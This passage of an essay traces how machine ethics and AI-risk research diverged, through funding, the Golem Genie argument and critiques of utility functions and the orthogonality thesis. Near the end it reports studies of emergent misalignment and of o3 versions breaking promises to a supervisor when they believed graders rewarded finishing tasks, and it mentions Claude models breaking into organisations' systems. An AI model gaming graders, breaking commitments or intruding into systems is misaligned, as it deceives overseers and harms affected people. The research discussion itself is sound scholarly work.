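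Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has claimed that apocalyptic talk about AI served to win research money. He mainly meant the roboticist Hans Moravec and the writer Ray Kurzweil, who promised a glorious future more than they warned of a terrible one. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) explain what Geraci calls Apocalyptic AI, whose believers feel trapped by slow brains and mortal bodies and expect to escape by uploading their minds into machines. Geraci traces this story's structure to Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world.

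Of these grants, Musk's gift is the best evidence for the claim. FLI's announcement of the winners mentions that Bill Gates, Musk and Stephen Hawking were concerned that powerful AI might have "potentially disastrous" consequences. Musk probably would not have given $10 million without the warnings about superintelligence.

But at the time, Musk said he was committing the money because he agreed with the many leading AI researchers who had signed FLI's open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, also played down fears of an apocalypse when he announced the grants, saying that the danger of the *Terminator* scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues". Nearly two thirds of the summaries of the winning proposals don't mention machines as generally capable as people. The Navy, which spent more than FLI did in that round, justified its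 award by citing self-driving cars and disaster rescue.

Geraci's claim can mean that apocalyptic talk attracted money or that people talked that way to attract it. The 2015 grants give some support to the first reading and very little to the second. Yudkowsky originally planned to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible, and his alarm about superintelligence made that plan look dangerous, so he seems unlikely to have invented the alarm to raise money. The grants don't settle whether Moravec's and Kurzweil's promises brought money to robotics laboratories, which is closer to what Geraci had in mind.

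### Grants that followed the split

The big grants came too late to have caused the separation. Allen and Wallach were already writing about two communities in 2012, before the Navy's award in 2014 and Musk's gift in 2015.

The early, smaller sums probably mattered more. The NSF's $110,631 helped the Andersons bring machine ethicists together at the 2005 symposium, and donations let SIAI's staff work full time outside universities. With this money, each group could organise itself before it needed the other, whether or not the funders wanted a split.

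Later funders could still widen or narrow the gap. Wallach got his $180,000 because, as he wrote in his proposal, researchers were "often unaware of efforts in complementary fields" and were repeating one another's work. Steve Omohundro, whose ideas about instrumental goals had influenced Bostrom, welcomed the Navy's award in an interview with Tucker. In 2016 Open Philanthropy supported Russell's new centre at Berkeley, where possible research topics included how to make trade-offs between people and what properties an ideal system of values would have. Machine ethicists had been working on similar questions for years, but this money went to a centre led by a computer scientist.

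The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then narrowed its criteria, limiting its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* to research on making artificial general intelligence more robust or beneficial. Machine ethicists could still apply, but they had to connect their work to that goal. Peter Stone of the University of Texas did so and received $200,000 for a project on teamwork and moral feedback for robots. In the same round, FLI gave $276,000 for Marcus Hutter's formal study of how to control a universal AI.

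The US government still funds research on the ethics of care robots. UNH (2025) reported that Jing Wang, a nursing professor at the University of New Hampshire, had won $394,282 from the National Institutes of Health in 2024 for a two-year study of robots in dementia care. That is more than twice the total of the Andersons' two NSF awards in the table. But Wang is studying how to introduce the robots in a way that respects patients' values and rights, which is closer to AI ethics than to machine ethics.

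AI companies now do much of the alignment research themselves, which provides a source of money that hardly existed when SIAI was looking for donors. When Anthropic investigated its models' break-ins in 2026, it both paid for the research and sold the models.

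## The case that machine ethics fails for very powerful systems

Separate employers, journals and funders made it easy for the two communities to ignore each other. But some people in the AI risk community had read machine ethics, and they thought it would fail for the machines they feared. Muehlhauser and Helm made this case in their 2012 chapter. They started from the proposal to program an AI to want what people want before it becomes too powerful to control. They thought this might be the only lasting solution, but doubted that anyone could yet say precisely enough what people want.

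### The Golem Genie

Suppose an unstoppably powerful genie tells you that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone describes to it.

Muehlhauser and Helm called this a Golem Genie, after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories follows its orders to the letter. A golem told to polish a dish might keep polishing until the dish was as thin as paper. The genie has two dangerous properties. *Superpower* means it can reshape the world by methods nobody expects. *Literalness* means it recognises only precise specifications and lacks the common sense people use to fill in the gaps.

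They expected a superintelligent machine to have both properties, and called it a "machine superoptimizer". They could then test any moral theory by imagining a superoptimizer pursuing it and asking whether you would want the result.

This test is harder to pass than the usual ones because the machine takes whichever action scores highest under its theory, and superpower gives it far more actions to choose from. Flaws in the theory hardly matter in a care robot that maximizes pleasure and might choose between music, conversation and a snack, but they can do much more harm in a superoptimizer that chooses among all the ways of rearranging the matter within its reach.

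Philosophers test moral theories against strange cases. A theory that makes promises binding, for example, might imply that somebody who has promised to meet you for lunch shouldn't stop to save the victim of a car crash. Muehlhauser and Helm observed that critics seem to have found some repugnant implication in every consistent set of principles. Many of these cases would never arise for a machine working in a hospital, but a superoptimizer may bring one about because it looks for whatever outcome scores highest.

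John Danaher liked the thought experiment but warned, in a two-part commentary for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), that such stories can encourage sloppy reasoning. He therefore restated the argument as a series of premises. In the IEET commentary's second part, the central steps are roughly these:

1. If the best available moral theory has disastrous implications when somebody follows it strictly, a superintelligent machine that follows it will probably bring them about.
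2. The best available moral theories all have at least one such implication.
3. So a machine with the best available moral theory is still likely to be disastrous.

The first premise depends on superpower and literalness. To support the second, Muehlhauser and Helm tried out several theories.

### Pleasure, suffering and desire

Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that we should maximize pleasure, so anyone programming it into a machine has to define pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm quoted the Andersons' own warning that there "can be no vagueness in the programming of a machine". They then took a definition from neuroscience, in which pleasure is a gloss that certain brain regions add to sensations, not a sensation itself. A superoptimizer with this definition might use drugs or surgery to add the gloss to everything people feel. Or it might add the gloss to one experience that takes few resources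 to provide, such as lying motionless on the ground.

A broader definition might count any reward signal as pleasure, including one in a computer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human life uses 1,000 units of resources and produces 10 units of pleasure, while a tiny digital mind uses 1 unit and produces 1. A million units of resources would then produce 10,000 units of pleasure in people or 1,000,000 in tiny minds, so the machine would build tiny minds instead of supporting people.

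A machine that minimized human suffering would probably kill everyone painlessly, because the surest way to end all suffering is to leave no one alive to suffer. Its designers could forbid killing, but the machine might then keep everyone permanently unconscious.

A powerful machine built to satisfy people's desires could also produce a bad outcome, even though people presumably don't desire any of the outcomes above. People's desires conflict, as when two runners both want to win the same race. One person's desires can also be inconsistent, since people may choose differently when the same options are described in different words. No machine can satisfy all of these desires as they stand. It could more easily satisfy everyone by rewiring their brains so that they wanted only to lie quietly on the ground.

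More casual suggestions also fail this test. Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* mentions an argument that an AI would value people for the diversity of their ideas, but a superoptimizer that wanted diverse ideas might alter people's minds to get more of them.

A machine ethicist could accept all of this and continue their work. The Andersons had rejected Bentham's theory years earlier, and many of their colleagues preferred rules or learning from cases. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore had to show that those approaches would fail too.

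### Rules outside and inside the goals

Some of their objections to rules were old. Rules can conflict or leave gaps, and a rule against harming people doesn't help when every option, including doing nothing, harms somebody. Danaher was not troubled by the last problem because he thought a true dilemma has no right answer for a machine to find.

The objections specific to a superoptimizer depend on where its designers put the rules. Suppose a machine's goal is to maximize pleasure, and a separate component forbids it to operate on people's brains. That component obstructs the goal, so the machine could delete it or build a second machine without it. It could also look for a loophole in the rule's wording. The designers would have to find every loophole before the machine did.

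Arkin's ethical governor has this structure, since it checks actions that another part of the robot proposes. It is a reasonable design for a robot that can't edit its own software or build another robot. Muehlhauser and Helm's objection applies only when the machine can get around the check and has a goal that gives it a reason to.

Designers could instead make obedience to the rule part of the goal. The machine would then have no reason to remove the rule, but the designers would have to define its terms, including "harm" and "human." If "harm" means a pain signal in the brain, the machine could prevent harm by blocking the signal, which is the same problem that arises with pleasure.

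A later philosophical paper, *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, agrees that giving machines a rule-based morality is not an easy way to make them safe. It argues that machines following such a morality might pose distinctive risks even if engineers implemented it perfectly.

Muehlhauser and Helm admitted that they couldn't show that every moral theory would fail. They listed more than a dozen that they had no space to examine and invited readers to test them. One was W. D. Ross's theory of *prima facie* duties, which the Andersons had programmed into MedEthEx, one of the best-known working systems in the field. The MedEthEx version would probably have failed, because of the clause that breaks down when a machine has more options.

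### Learning from cases, and the tank that probably never was

Guarini, McLaren, and Rzepka and Araki had proposed letting machines learn general moral principles from particular cases. I. J. Good, whom the AI risk community claimed as a founder, had suggested much the same in 1982. He imagined giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people called ethical, along with discussions of ethics, and letting it work out a consistent theory.

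Muehlhauser and Helm thought it was unsafe for a superoptimizer to learn ethics from example cases. The cases might share some accidental feature, and the machine might learn that feature instead of the morally relevant one. A superintelligence would also create situations so new that no earlier case could prepare it.

They illustrated the danger with a well-known story in which the army trained a neural network to recognise tanks in a forest, using photographs with and without tanks. The network did well on these and on photographs the researchers had held back, but it failed on a new set from the same forest. The original photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day, and the network had learned to tell sunny weather from cloudy weather.

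The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of it and finds no original source for any of them. In some versions, the network had to distinguish American tanks from Soviet ones, or real tanks from plywood. In others, it told the photos apart by the time of day or by how the film had been developed. One man remembered hearing a version in 1984 that was about pigeons.

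The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist. He recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles around the early 1960s on a network that could detect tanks, and suggesting that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. The talk may have been about a Philco-Ford project led by Laveen Kanal, who later wrote that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

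Muehlhauser and Helm also left out a warning about the tank story. They cited a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus that calls it a "legend", but the words they quoted match a book Hubert Dreyfus published the same year, which tells the story as fact. *Detecting Tanks* (2015) points out that neither version gives a source. Yudkowsky was more careful in 2008, when he said the story might not be true.

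Their general point doesn't depend on the tank story. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a real program for detecting pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. But real failures are often less complete than the one in the story. In one study described in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a program trained to recognise cars in one collection of photographs got 57 per cent right in that collection and 36 per cent right in another. It had learned something about cars, as well as something specific to the first collection. Partial success like this may be acceptable when people can retrain the program, but much less so when they have only one attempt.

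Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that a goal system has to be explicit to be safe, and they cited a paper by Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer in support. On this point, they sided with the logicians of machine ethics against those who wanted machines to learn.

### One theory with many settings

Explicit theories can also be incomplete. In *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) examined theories that judge actions by their consequences, which some machine ethicists had suggested as a basis for artificial moral agents. They found many "free variables", which are choices that the theory leaves open and on which people's intuitions conflict.

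LessWrong's *Moral divergence*, a summary of the paper, gives examples of how utilitarians disagree. Those who want to maximize pleasure disagree about how much each pleasant or painful state is worth. Those who want to satisfy preferences disagree about what a preference is, and about whether one is satisfied when somebody only believes that she got what she wanted. All of them need some way to combine different people's scores. Suppose a machine can bring about a population of 10 people with a well-being of 8 each, or one of 20 people with 5 each. The first has the higher average, and the second has the higher total, 100 against 80. Programmers who wrote only "maximize well-being" would not have told the machine which to choose.

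The differences between versions of utilitarianism seem not to matter much in everyday life, since their supporters recommend roughly similar actions. Shulman and colleagues warned against expecting the same of machines. Psychological research suggested that people reach many moral judgments by unconscious intuition and justify them with a theory afterwards. Two utilitarians may therefore agree because they share intuitions that neither has written down. A machine with only the written theory would lack those intuitions, so it might do something that no human supporter of the theory would consider.

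Muehlhauser and Helm cited more evidence that people are poor guides to their own values. In one experiment, men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The researchers then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained a choice they hadn't made. Some who had picked the photograph of a solemn woman gave answers like "I like her smile".

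Danaher wasn't sure that the psychology strengthened the argument. The psychology doesn't affect the claim that a superoptimizer would pursue a bad definition of pleasure to the end, but it matters for anyone who hopes to get a good definition by asking people what they value, or who trains a machine on an ethicist's explanations.

Shulman and colleagues were fairly friendly to machine ethics in their conclusion. They wrote that it would have to draw on moral psychology to succeed fully. They were also wary of letting machines learn values from cases, but they wanted machine ethics to improve.

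### Safety engineering in place of ethics

In his 2013 paper *Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach*, Roman Yampolskiy argued that attempts to let machines make ethical decisions were misguided. He wanted to replace machine ethics with a new science of safety engineering, and he challenged researchers to develop systems that could prove they were safe even while improving themselves.

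Yampolskiy and Fox were equally blunt, writing that the field had grown rapidly without making real progress and that most of its papers did little more than argue about whether a machine should be Kantian, utilitarian or something else. This was unfair to the people who had built working programs. It also overlooked Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer, which had been asking for proofs of good behaviour since at least 2006. But those proofs were about whether an action obeyed an ethical code, whereas Yampolskiy and Fox wanted a proof that a machine would keep its values after rewriting itself.

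Yampolskiy and Fox's best argument was that tests like the Moral Turing Test from "Prolegomena" measure "prediction power, not motivation to act on moral principles". A competent swindler must be able to say exactly what an honest person would do, since the fraud depends on it, so the two might give identical answers on a written test of honesty.

They added that people make moral mistakes even by their own standards, so a machine that copied us perfectly would copy those mistakes too. Allen and his co-authors had pointed this out themselves. They wanted machines to be "inherently stable and safe", preferably with mathematical proof, rather than Moor's full ethical agents, which deliberate about what is right and may reach uncertain conclusions.

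But a proof of safety needs a definition of safety. Yampolskiy and Fox thought a safe machine needed human-friendly values, not just predictable behavior, and they warned that a machine that optimized one value and neglected the rest would probably be disastrous. Somebody would therefore have to work out what all those values are and how they fit together, which was a large part of what machine ethicists were trying to do.

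### A machine ethics for superoptimizers

Muehlhauser and Helm did not share Yampolskiy's dislike of the name "machine ethics". They described their proposal as a step towards a machine ethics for an intelligence explosion, and approvingly quoted Moor's remark that "more powerful machines need more powerful machine ethics". Their chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, was titled "The Singularity and Machine Ethics".

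They recommended *ideal preference* theories, which hold that what is good for people is what they would want if they knew more and had thought it through. Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition is one example. Such theories can take account of people's desires about their own desires. For example, if Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, a machine that only satisfied her immediate desires would keep bringing her cake. Ideal preference theories also leave room for moral progress, because they don't permanently fix anyone's present opinions.

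Their most specific suggestion came from neuroscience. The brain seems to have several systems for valuing things. One repeats whatever worked before, even in situations that are only slightly similar. Another predicts an action's consequences and evaluates them. People's inconsistent choices may result from conflicts between these systems. If the second system is more consistent than our behaviour, researchers might be able to extract a utility function from it that they couldn't infer from our choices.

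This proposal may not pass the superoptimizer test. A literal genie would need exact instructions for working out what people would want if they knew more, and small errors in those instructions might matter a great deal. Muehlhauser and Helm listed this among their open questions, along with whose values to use and whether different people's values would converge. In the LessWrong discussion *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*, a commenter complained that the draft had a lot about the problem and very little about what a solution would need to look like.

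### Was anybody building such a machine?

One reply is that machine ethicists never claimed to have a theory for a superoptimizer. Shulman and colleagues themselves described the field as concerned with machines of limited ability, and Susan Leigh Anderson limited her work to narrow domains. Even if MedEthEx's principles would produce terrible results in a superoptimizer, that is no reason for a doctor not to use the program.

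The reply is weaker where machine ethicists made larger claims. Bringsjord's group had suggested that logic could prevent robots from taking over the world. J. Storrs Hall thought that machines might be more moral than we are, partly because criminality in humans correlates with low IQ. Muehlhauser and Helm answered that a machine's intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with whatever makes people with high IQs commit fewer crimes.

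Other critics doubted that a machine would maximize its goal so literally. In his IEET commentary, Danaher said he didn't know enough about programming to judge whether this literalness was credible. But he thought that if a machine behaved bizarrely when it followed its rules, its developers might stop developing it. This would work only if the bizarre behaviour showed up early. A machine that maximizes pleasure might play music and tell jokes through years of testing, because it can't yet do anything that scores higher.

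Danaher also asked whether the argument set too strict a standard. Philosophers often reject a theory because of one counterexample in some possible world, but nobody holds engineers to that standard. He could see a reason to apply it here, since a vastly powerful machine might eventually be able to bring about any physically possible world. The standard therefore makes sense for a machine with superpower, but little sense for a robot confined to a hospital ward.

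Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who thought an intelligence explosion was probable, attacked the literal maximizer more directly. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he discussed a hypothetical well-meaning AI that makes people happy by attaching their brains to a dopamine drip. He argued elsewhere that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be confused about much else, and would never become powerful.

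The AI risk community usually answered that the machine might know its designers would hate the dopamine drip and still attach everyone to it, because its goal was to increase dopamine, not to do what they meant. The designers couldn't solve this by telling it to do what they meant, because they would have to set its goals before it was clever enough to understand the instruction.

This answer changes the argument. The Golem Genie "recognizes only precise specifications", which suggests that it fails to understand. The revised argument assumes only that a machine can understand things its goals give it no reason to care about, so the argument applies whether or not the machine has common sense.

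Some machine ethicists had their own version of the problem of machines taking instructions too literally. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argued in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that existing ways of programming ethics lead machines to interpret moral requirements too strictly, too flexibly or too unpredictably. His argument did not require a machine with power over the whole universe.

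### Language models know what people mean

The Golem Genie, a superoptimizer imagined in 2012, looks dated next to modern language models. These models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can discuss harm and pleasure sensibly without being given an exact definition of either. GPT-4o rejected Thorstad's idea of giving everyone tumours, which the Golem Genie would have carried out.

Events have also happened in a different order than the AI risk community expected. Engineers now have machines that understand an instruction such as "do what we mean" and are still weak enough for people to retrain. Muehlhauser and Helm also assumed a different design, a future machine with a utility function over states of the world. In a footnote to their chapter, they explain that they did not mean reinforcement learning agents, because such an agent might seize control of its own reward and might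 never become superintelligent. Companies have since used reinforcement learning to train their most capable language models.

The possibility that a system will take instructions too literally because it doesn't understand them is no longer a good reason to expect disaster. Yampolskiy and Fox's distinction between prediction and motivation has held up much better.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on code with security holes. The model then behaved harmfully when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this happened about 20 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and about 50 per cent with the more capable GPT-4.1. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that other researchers have produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and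 recommendations for extreme sports. It has also appeared when models learned to cheat during a company's ordinary reinforcement training.

The models may not have lost their understanding of good behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to about 41 per cent, and the model's score on a test of honesty fell from 56 to 46 per cent. The researchers had already found a pattern of internal activity that made the original model more honest. Adding this pattern to the misaligned model raised its honesty score to between 75 and 79 per cent and cut the share of misaligned answers by about half. The pattern still worked after the bad training, but this is only indirect evidence about knowledge, since a pattern that makes answers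 more honest is not the same as an understanding of honesty.

Emergent misalignment also supports the older worry about learning from cases. Betley's team trained a model on examples of bad code, and it learned something much broader than how to write bad code. Good examples might generalise just as broadly. But *Knowingly Wrong* also cites work in which later harmless training hid the misalignment from general tests and left it intact for prompts that resembled the original training. Such a model would have passed a test made up of ordinary moral questions.

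Højmark and colleagues tested motivation more directly. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's work. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about the developers' wishes and a model that cares only about the grader will behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

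The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that left out safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could recognise a promise, and its written reasoning often stated the choice explicitly. It mostly kept the promise when it predicted that honesty would score well. Comparison with the other copy suggests that the 9 per cent rate of broken promises did not reflect good character.

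The researchers trained these beliefs into the model because a model that read them in its instructions might suspect a test. In one transcript, which they admit they picked for effect, a model sided with the users because it reasoned that graders would reward it for doing so. The Moral Turing Test has almost exactly the same difficulty. A model that tries to please its examiner can get full marks on a moral examination, and the examiner can't tell from those marks what the model would do if it believed the examiner wanted something else.

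These experiments are limited because the o3 versions lacked the safety training that a company would normally add before release, and the documents had given them many false beliefs. Breaking a promise to finish some code is also far less extreme than filling the universe with tiny minds. The results show that a model can identify the right answer without reliably acting on it, but not that it has a single goal it would pursue regardless of the consequences.

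The Andersons' reminder robot did not have this fault, because it used its principle to choose each action. If an ethicist approved of the principle and the robot's information was correct, the robot would do what the ethicist had approved. But it represented medicine, promises and people only as a few numbers, so it depended entirely on somebody having chosen the right ones. A language model can supply much of the missing understanding. Its developers then have to find out whether that understanding determines its behaviour, and they can't do so just by asking it.

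## The case that early alignment research was speculative and philosophically narrow

Machine ethicists mostly objected that nobody could use Friendly AI yet, and rarely said that it was wrong. Other philosophers and two magazine editors were harsher. They thought the AI risk community treated ethics as if it were arithmetic and misunderstood how an intelligent being treats its own goals.

### Safety research for machines that did not exist

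In their 2012 chapter, Allen and Wallach considered Yudkowsky's work on stable goal systems, which would let an AI become more advanced without losing its original purpose. They agreed that such a system would also be valuable for artificial moral agents, but asked whether anybody would manage to design one and what other technology engineers would need before they could use the design. They also thought machine learning would obviously help machines acquire skills, including moral ones, but they considered it speculative to discuss applying sophisticated methods that nobody had yet developed.

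Allen was blunter in his 2011 essay for The New York Times. Machines that could follow moral principles, let alone understand them, seemed to him as far off as the coining of the word "robot" 91 years earlier. He thought people who predicted a singularity were extrapolating from the growth of computing power and assuming that intelligence is a kind of computation. *Colin Allen on Moral Machines in the NYTimes*, a 2012 post on the blog he ran with Wallach, called the essay an excellent summary of the state of machine ethics, so Allen was probably not alone in his scepticism.

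Allen proposed a more modest project. A car with a breathalyser wired to its ignition would treat a drinker who just wants to get home the same as a driver who had a couple of drinks with dinner and now has a sick four-year-old in the back seat. Allen wanted a car that could estimate the risk of an accident, let the driver override it, and record that the driver had taken responsibility. He thought engineers could build such systems immediately or within five to ten years.

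Wallach had made a similar complaint in Philosophy Now, that futurologists tended to "indulge highly speculative possibilities" when AI was still so primitive. For the foreseeable future, he expected machine morality to be mainly about keeping autonomous systems safe and making their actions reflect human values, which many people would now call alignment.

The AI risk community's best reply was that research on mistakes nobody could correct has to be done early. Researchers could study weaker machines first, but what they learned might not apply to stronger ones.

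The sceptics underestimated how quickly AI would advance. By 2026, AI systems could explain a moral principle, apply it to a new case, write software and work for more than a day without direction, as some of the Claude models did when they broke into real organisations' systems. Events have not refuted Allen's doubts about the singularity in the same way, because nobody has built a superintelligence. He was right that programs built from symbols with fixed meanings would not be flexible enough, and he listed statistical learning among the promising alternatives, though he didn't expect it to advance so far so soon.

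The AI risk community could still be wrong about what machines would be like, even if it was right about how capable they would become. Its early theory described an agent that chooses every action to serve a fixed final goal. A perfect agent of this kind would use its skills whenever they helped. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that most did not fully use their abilities to pursue a goal they were given. For example, most could estimate a block's height reasonably well from noisy measurements when this was their only task, but did much worse when it was part of a larger one.

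*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* offers a reason to expect this. A language model picks an intermediate step because it looks plausible given how people usually do such things, not merely because it could lead to the goal. A model asked to increase paperclip production might therefore suggest adding a second machine, but not melting down the local hospital. This account fits a model that has only learned to imitate text, but reinforcement learning also rewards steps that work, whether or not a person would have thought of them. Late in training, o3's behaviour in Højmark and colleagues' experiment depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted than it had early on. The old theory may therefore fit later systems better than it fits the models of 2025.

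*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) mentions some problems that have persisted as models improved: flattery of users, invented facts, unsafe use of tools, and explanations that misreport a model's reasoning. Flattery is easy to understand as the result of a misspecified objective, because a company that rewards answers people like will get some that are merely pleasing. It looks much less like the behavior of a machine guarding one goal against all interference. The ideas about proxy objectives have therefore held up better than the designs for stable goals.

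The early programs of machine ethics look no better by the same standard, since nobody built today's models by scoring duties from −2 to 2. Part of the AI risk community had also accepted the objection by 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set superintelligence aside.

### Ice cream and utility functions

Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, editors of The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, accused Friendly AI researchers of trying to turn ethics into a branch of mathematics. Their 2011 essay *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* focused on Yudkowsky's early definition of a friendly machine as one that does what people ask but causes no involuntary pain, death or alteration and tries to prevent them.

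Keiper and Schulman imagined a robot babysitter looking after a child who asks for ice cream. The request seems harmless, but the robot knows that too much fat and sugar is bad for children, and so is too little fat. The child may not have had dinner, or may be terribly sad. If he helps himself, the robot must also decide how much force it may use to stop him. They argued that to guarantee the child's well-being, the robot would first have to settle open questions in medicine, psychology, parenting and law.

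This example shows only that guarantees are hard to give. Human babysitters don't resolve open questions in nutritional science either, and most parents would be satisfied with a robot that made sensible guesses.

In Keiper and Schulman's other, harder case, a gunman is about to kill somebody, and an armed robot can prevent it only by shooting him. By Yudkowsky's definition, the robot fails whether it shoots or not. The right choice may depend on whether the gunman is a police officer, or whether his intended victim is a danger to others. Better predictions would make it clearer what will happen, but they wouldn't settle how much each outcome matters. Keiper and Schulman thought moral inquiry was about disagreements over that.

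Yudkowsky would have agreed with much of this. By 2004 he had replaced that definition with Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), which the essay doesn't discuss. CEV didn't assume that anyone had finished working out ethics. Yudkowsky wanted a machine that could cope with ethics being unfinished, while Keiper and Schulman thought that no increase in computing power would finish it.

The complaint about arithmetic has a more technical form. A utility function has to rank any two options or declare a tie, but some choices don't seem to work that way. Keiper and Schulman mention a child who wants to climb a tree, which is risky but may be good for her. Suppose her father thinks that letting her climb (*A*) is neither better nor worse than keeping her on the ground (*B*). If this were an exact tie, any small improvement to the climb, such as softer grass underneath (*A⁺*), would settle the matter.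 But he may still be torn. No utility function can represent his judgments, because

$$U(A) = U(B) \;\text{ and }\; U(A^+) > U(A) \quad\Rightarrow\quad U(A^+) > U(B)$$

and he doesn't think that *A⁺* is better than *B*.

An engineer can reply that the robot has to act, so it needs a number to choose by, even if the number doesn't measure anything real. That is reasonable for a robot babysitter, but a superoptimizer might reshape the world for a slight gain on a scale much more precise than anyone's values.

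Wallach joined the criticism in 2020 with the philosopher Shannon Vallor in *Moral machines*, a chapter that shares its main title with his 2009 book. They complain that people who work on value alignment favour terms that are convenient for computing, such as utility functions, goals, preferences and optimizers. None of these has ethical significance in itself, since a torturer also has goals and preferences. They argue that researchers should aim for virtue, or something like good character, instead of value alignment.

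The difference matters for the imaginary reminder robot that falsified its log. Its designers tried to deter lying with a penalty, and the robot weighed the penalty against its chance of getting caught. An honest person doesn't make that calculation, and if engineers could make a robot honest in this sense, they wouldn't have to keep adjusting the penalty.

*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) makes the stronger claim that a machine could learn acceptable values by imitating morally exemplary people, and that a machine with the virtue of temperance would not pose a control problem. Alignment researchers would welcome a temperate machine, but they would ask how to make one and how to distinguish it from a machine that imitates temperate people until it has a reason to stop. The philosopher Jakob Stenseke noted that several people had proposed virtue ethics for artificial moral agents but that hardly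 anyone had tried to implement it.

Machine ethicists faced a version of the same criticism. When the National Humanities Center hosted a discussion of Allen's essay, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy objected to its talk of machines following moral principles. Dancy is a moral particularist, someone who doubts that general principles determine what is right. He pointed out that juries can recognise negligence without general criteria for it. He suggested that neural networks might learn from cases much as children do, and that engineers might then copy what one machine had learned into another, which is impossible with people.

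Allen partly agreed. He regarded the principles in ethical theories as rules of thumb, useful for judging actions afterwards, and thought no higher rule could settle every conflict between them. Language models now learn from examples and engineers can copy them exactly, as Dancy imagined, but it is less clear whether they have also acquired a jury's judgment.

### Would a superintelligence reconsider its goals?

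Other philosophers attacked the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argued largely from premises Bostrom already accepted.

Petersen starts by asking what counts as a paperclip. Does a staple count, or a clip 20 nanometres long? Does a clip still count if no paper is left for it to hold and nobody is left to use it? Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine will have to work out the details of its own goal.

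This is puzzling because learning requires a standard of correctness. If the machine corrects its final goal by some further standard, then that standard was already its real final goal. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that the machine can aim for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and possible goals until they support one another, with all of them open to revision. People seem to do something similar when they work out what they want from life.

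He then argues that coherence leads to cooperation. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined a woman called Hortense who, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. But she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. A coherent agent would not have to force its future self to carry out its plans.

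A program that can copy itself has no clear boundary between its future self and its descendants, so it should cooperate with its descendants as well. Petersen also applies this argument in reverse. The machine is a successor of its human designers, so their goals are relevant to what its own goal is. They presumably wanted paperclips that somebody could use. The designers, in turn, are successors of other people, with no sharp line between one person's goals and another's. Petersen thinks making all these goals cohere would be close to ethical reasoning.

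He gave the whole argument about a 30 per cent chance of being right. He didn't assign odds to its parts, but a chain of six independent steps, each 82 per cent likely, would come out at about the same figure:

$$0.82^6 \approx 0.30$$

The step from descendants to designers is probably the weakest in Petersen's argument. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family shop can understand their hopes and still become a dentist without being incoherent. Petersen also made an exception for goals simple enough for programmers to specify completely, such as making objects of an exact shape from an exact alloy. If a machine could become superintelligent with a goal like that, he wrote, "we would still be in serious trouble".

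Müller and Cannon objected that the usual argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They also asked why a machine that can think about everything else would fail to think about its goal. They imagined a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. According to people who fear such a machine, it could realise that it might win by robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if somebody turns it off, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

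Müller and Cannon found this line arbitrary. The machine has to look beyond the board to think of the bank at all. An adult playing chess with a small child also looks beyond the board when she decides that the point is for both of them to enjoy themselves, and lets the child win.

Häggström replied that the machine could consider all these thoughts but would not necessarily accept them. Intelligence helps an agent reject false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "likely to reduce the number of Go games I win", then it may be false that killing everyone is bad. If it means "likely to increase suffering", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway, because reducing suffering isn't its goal.

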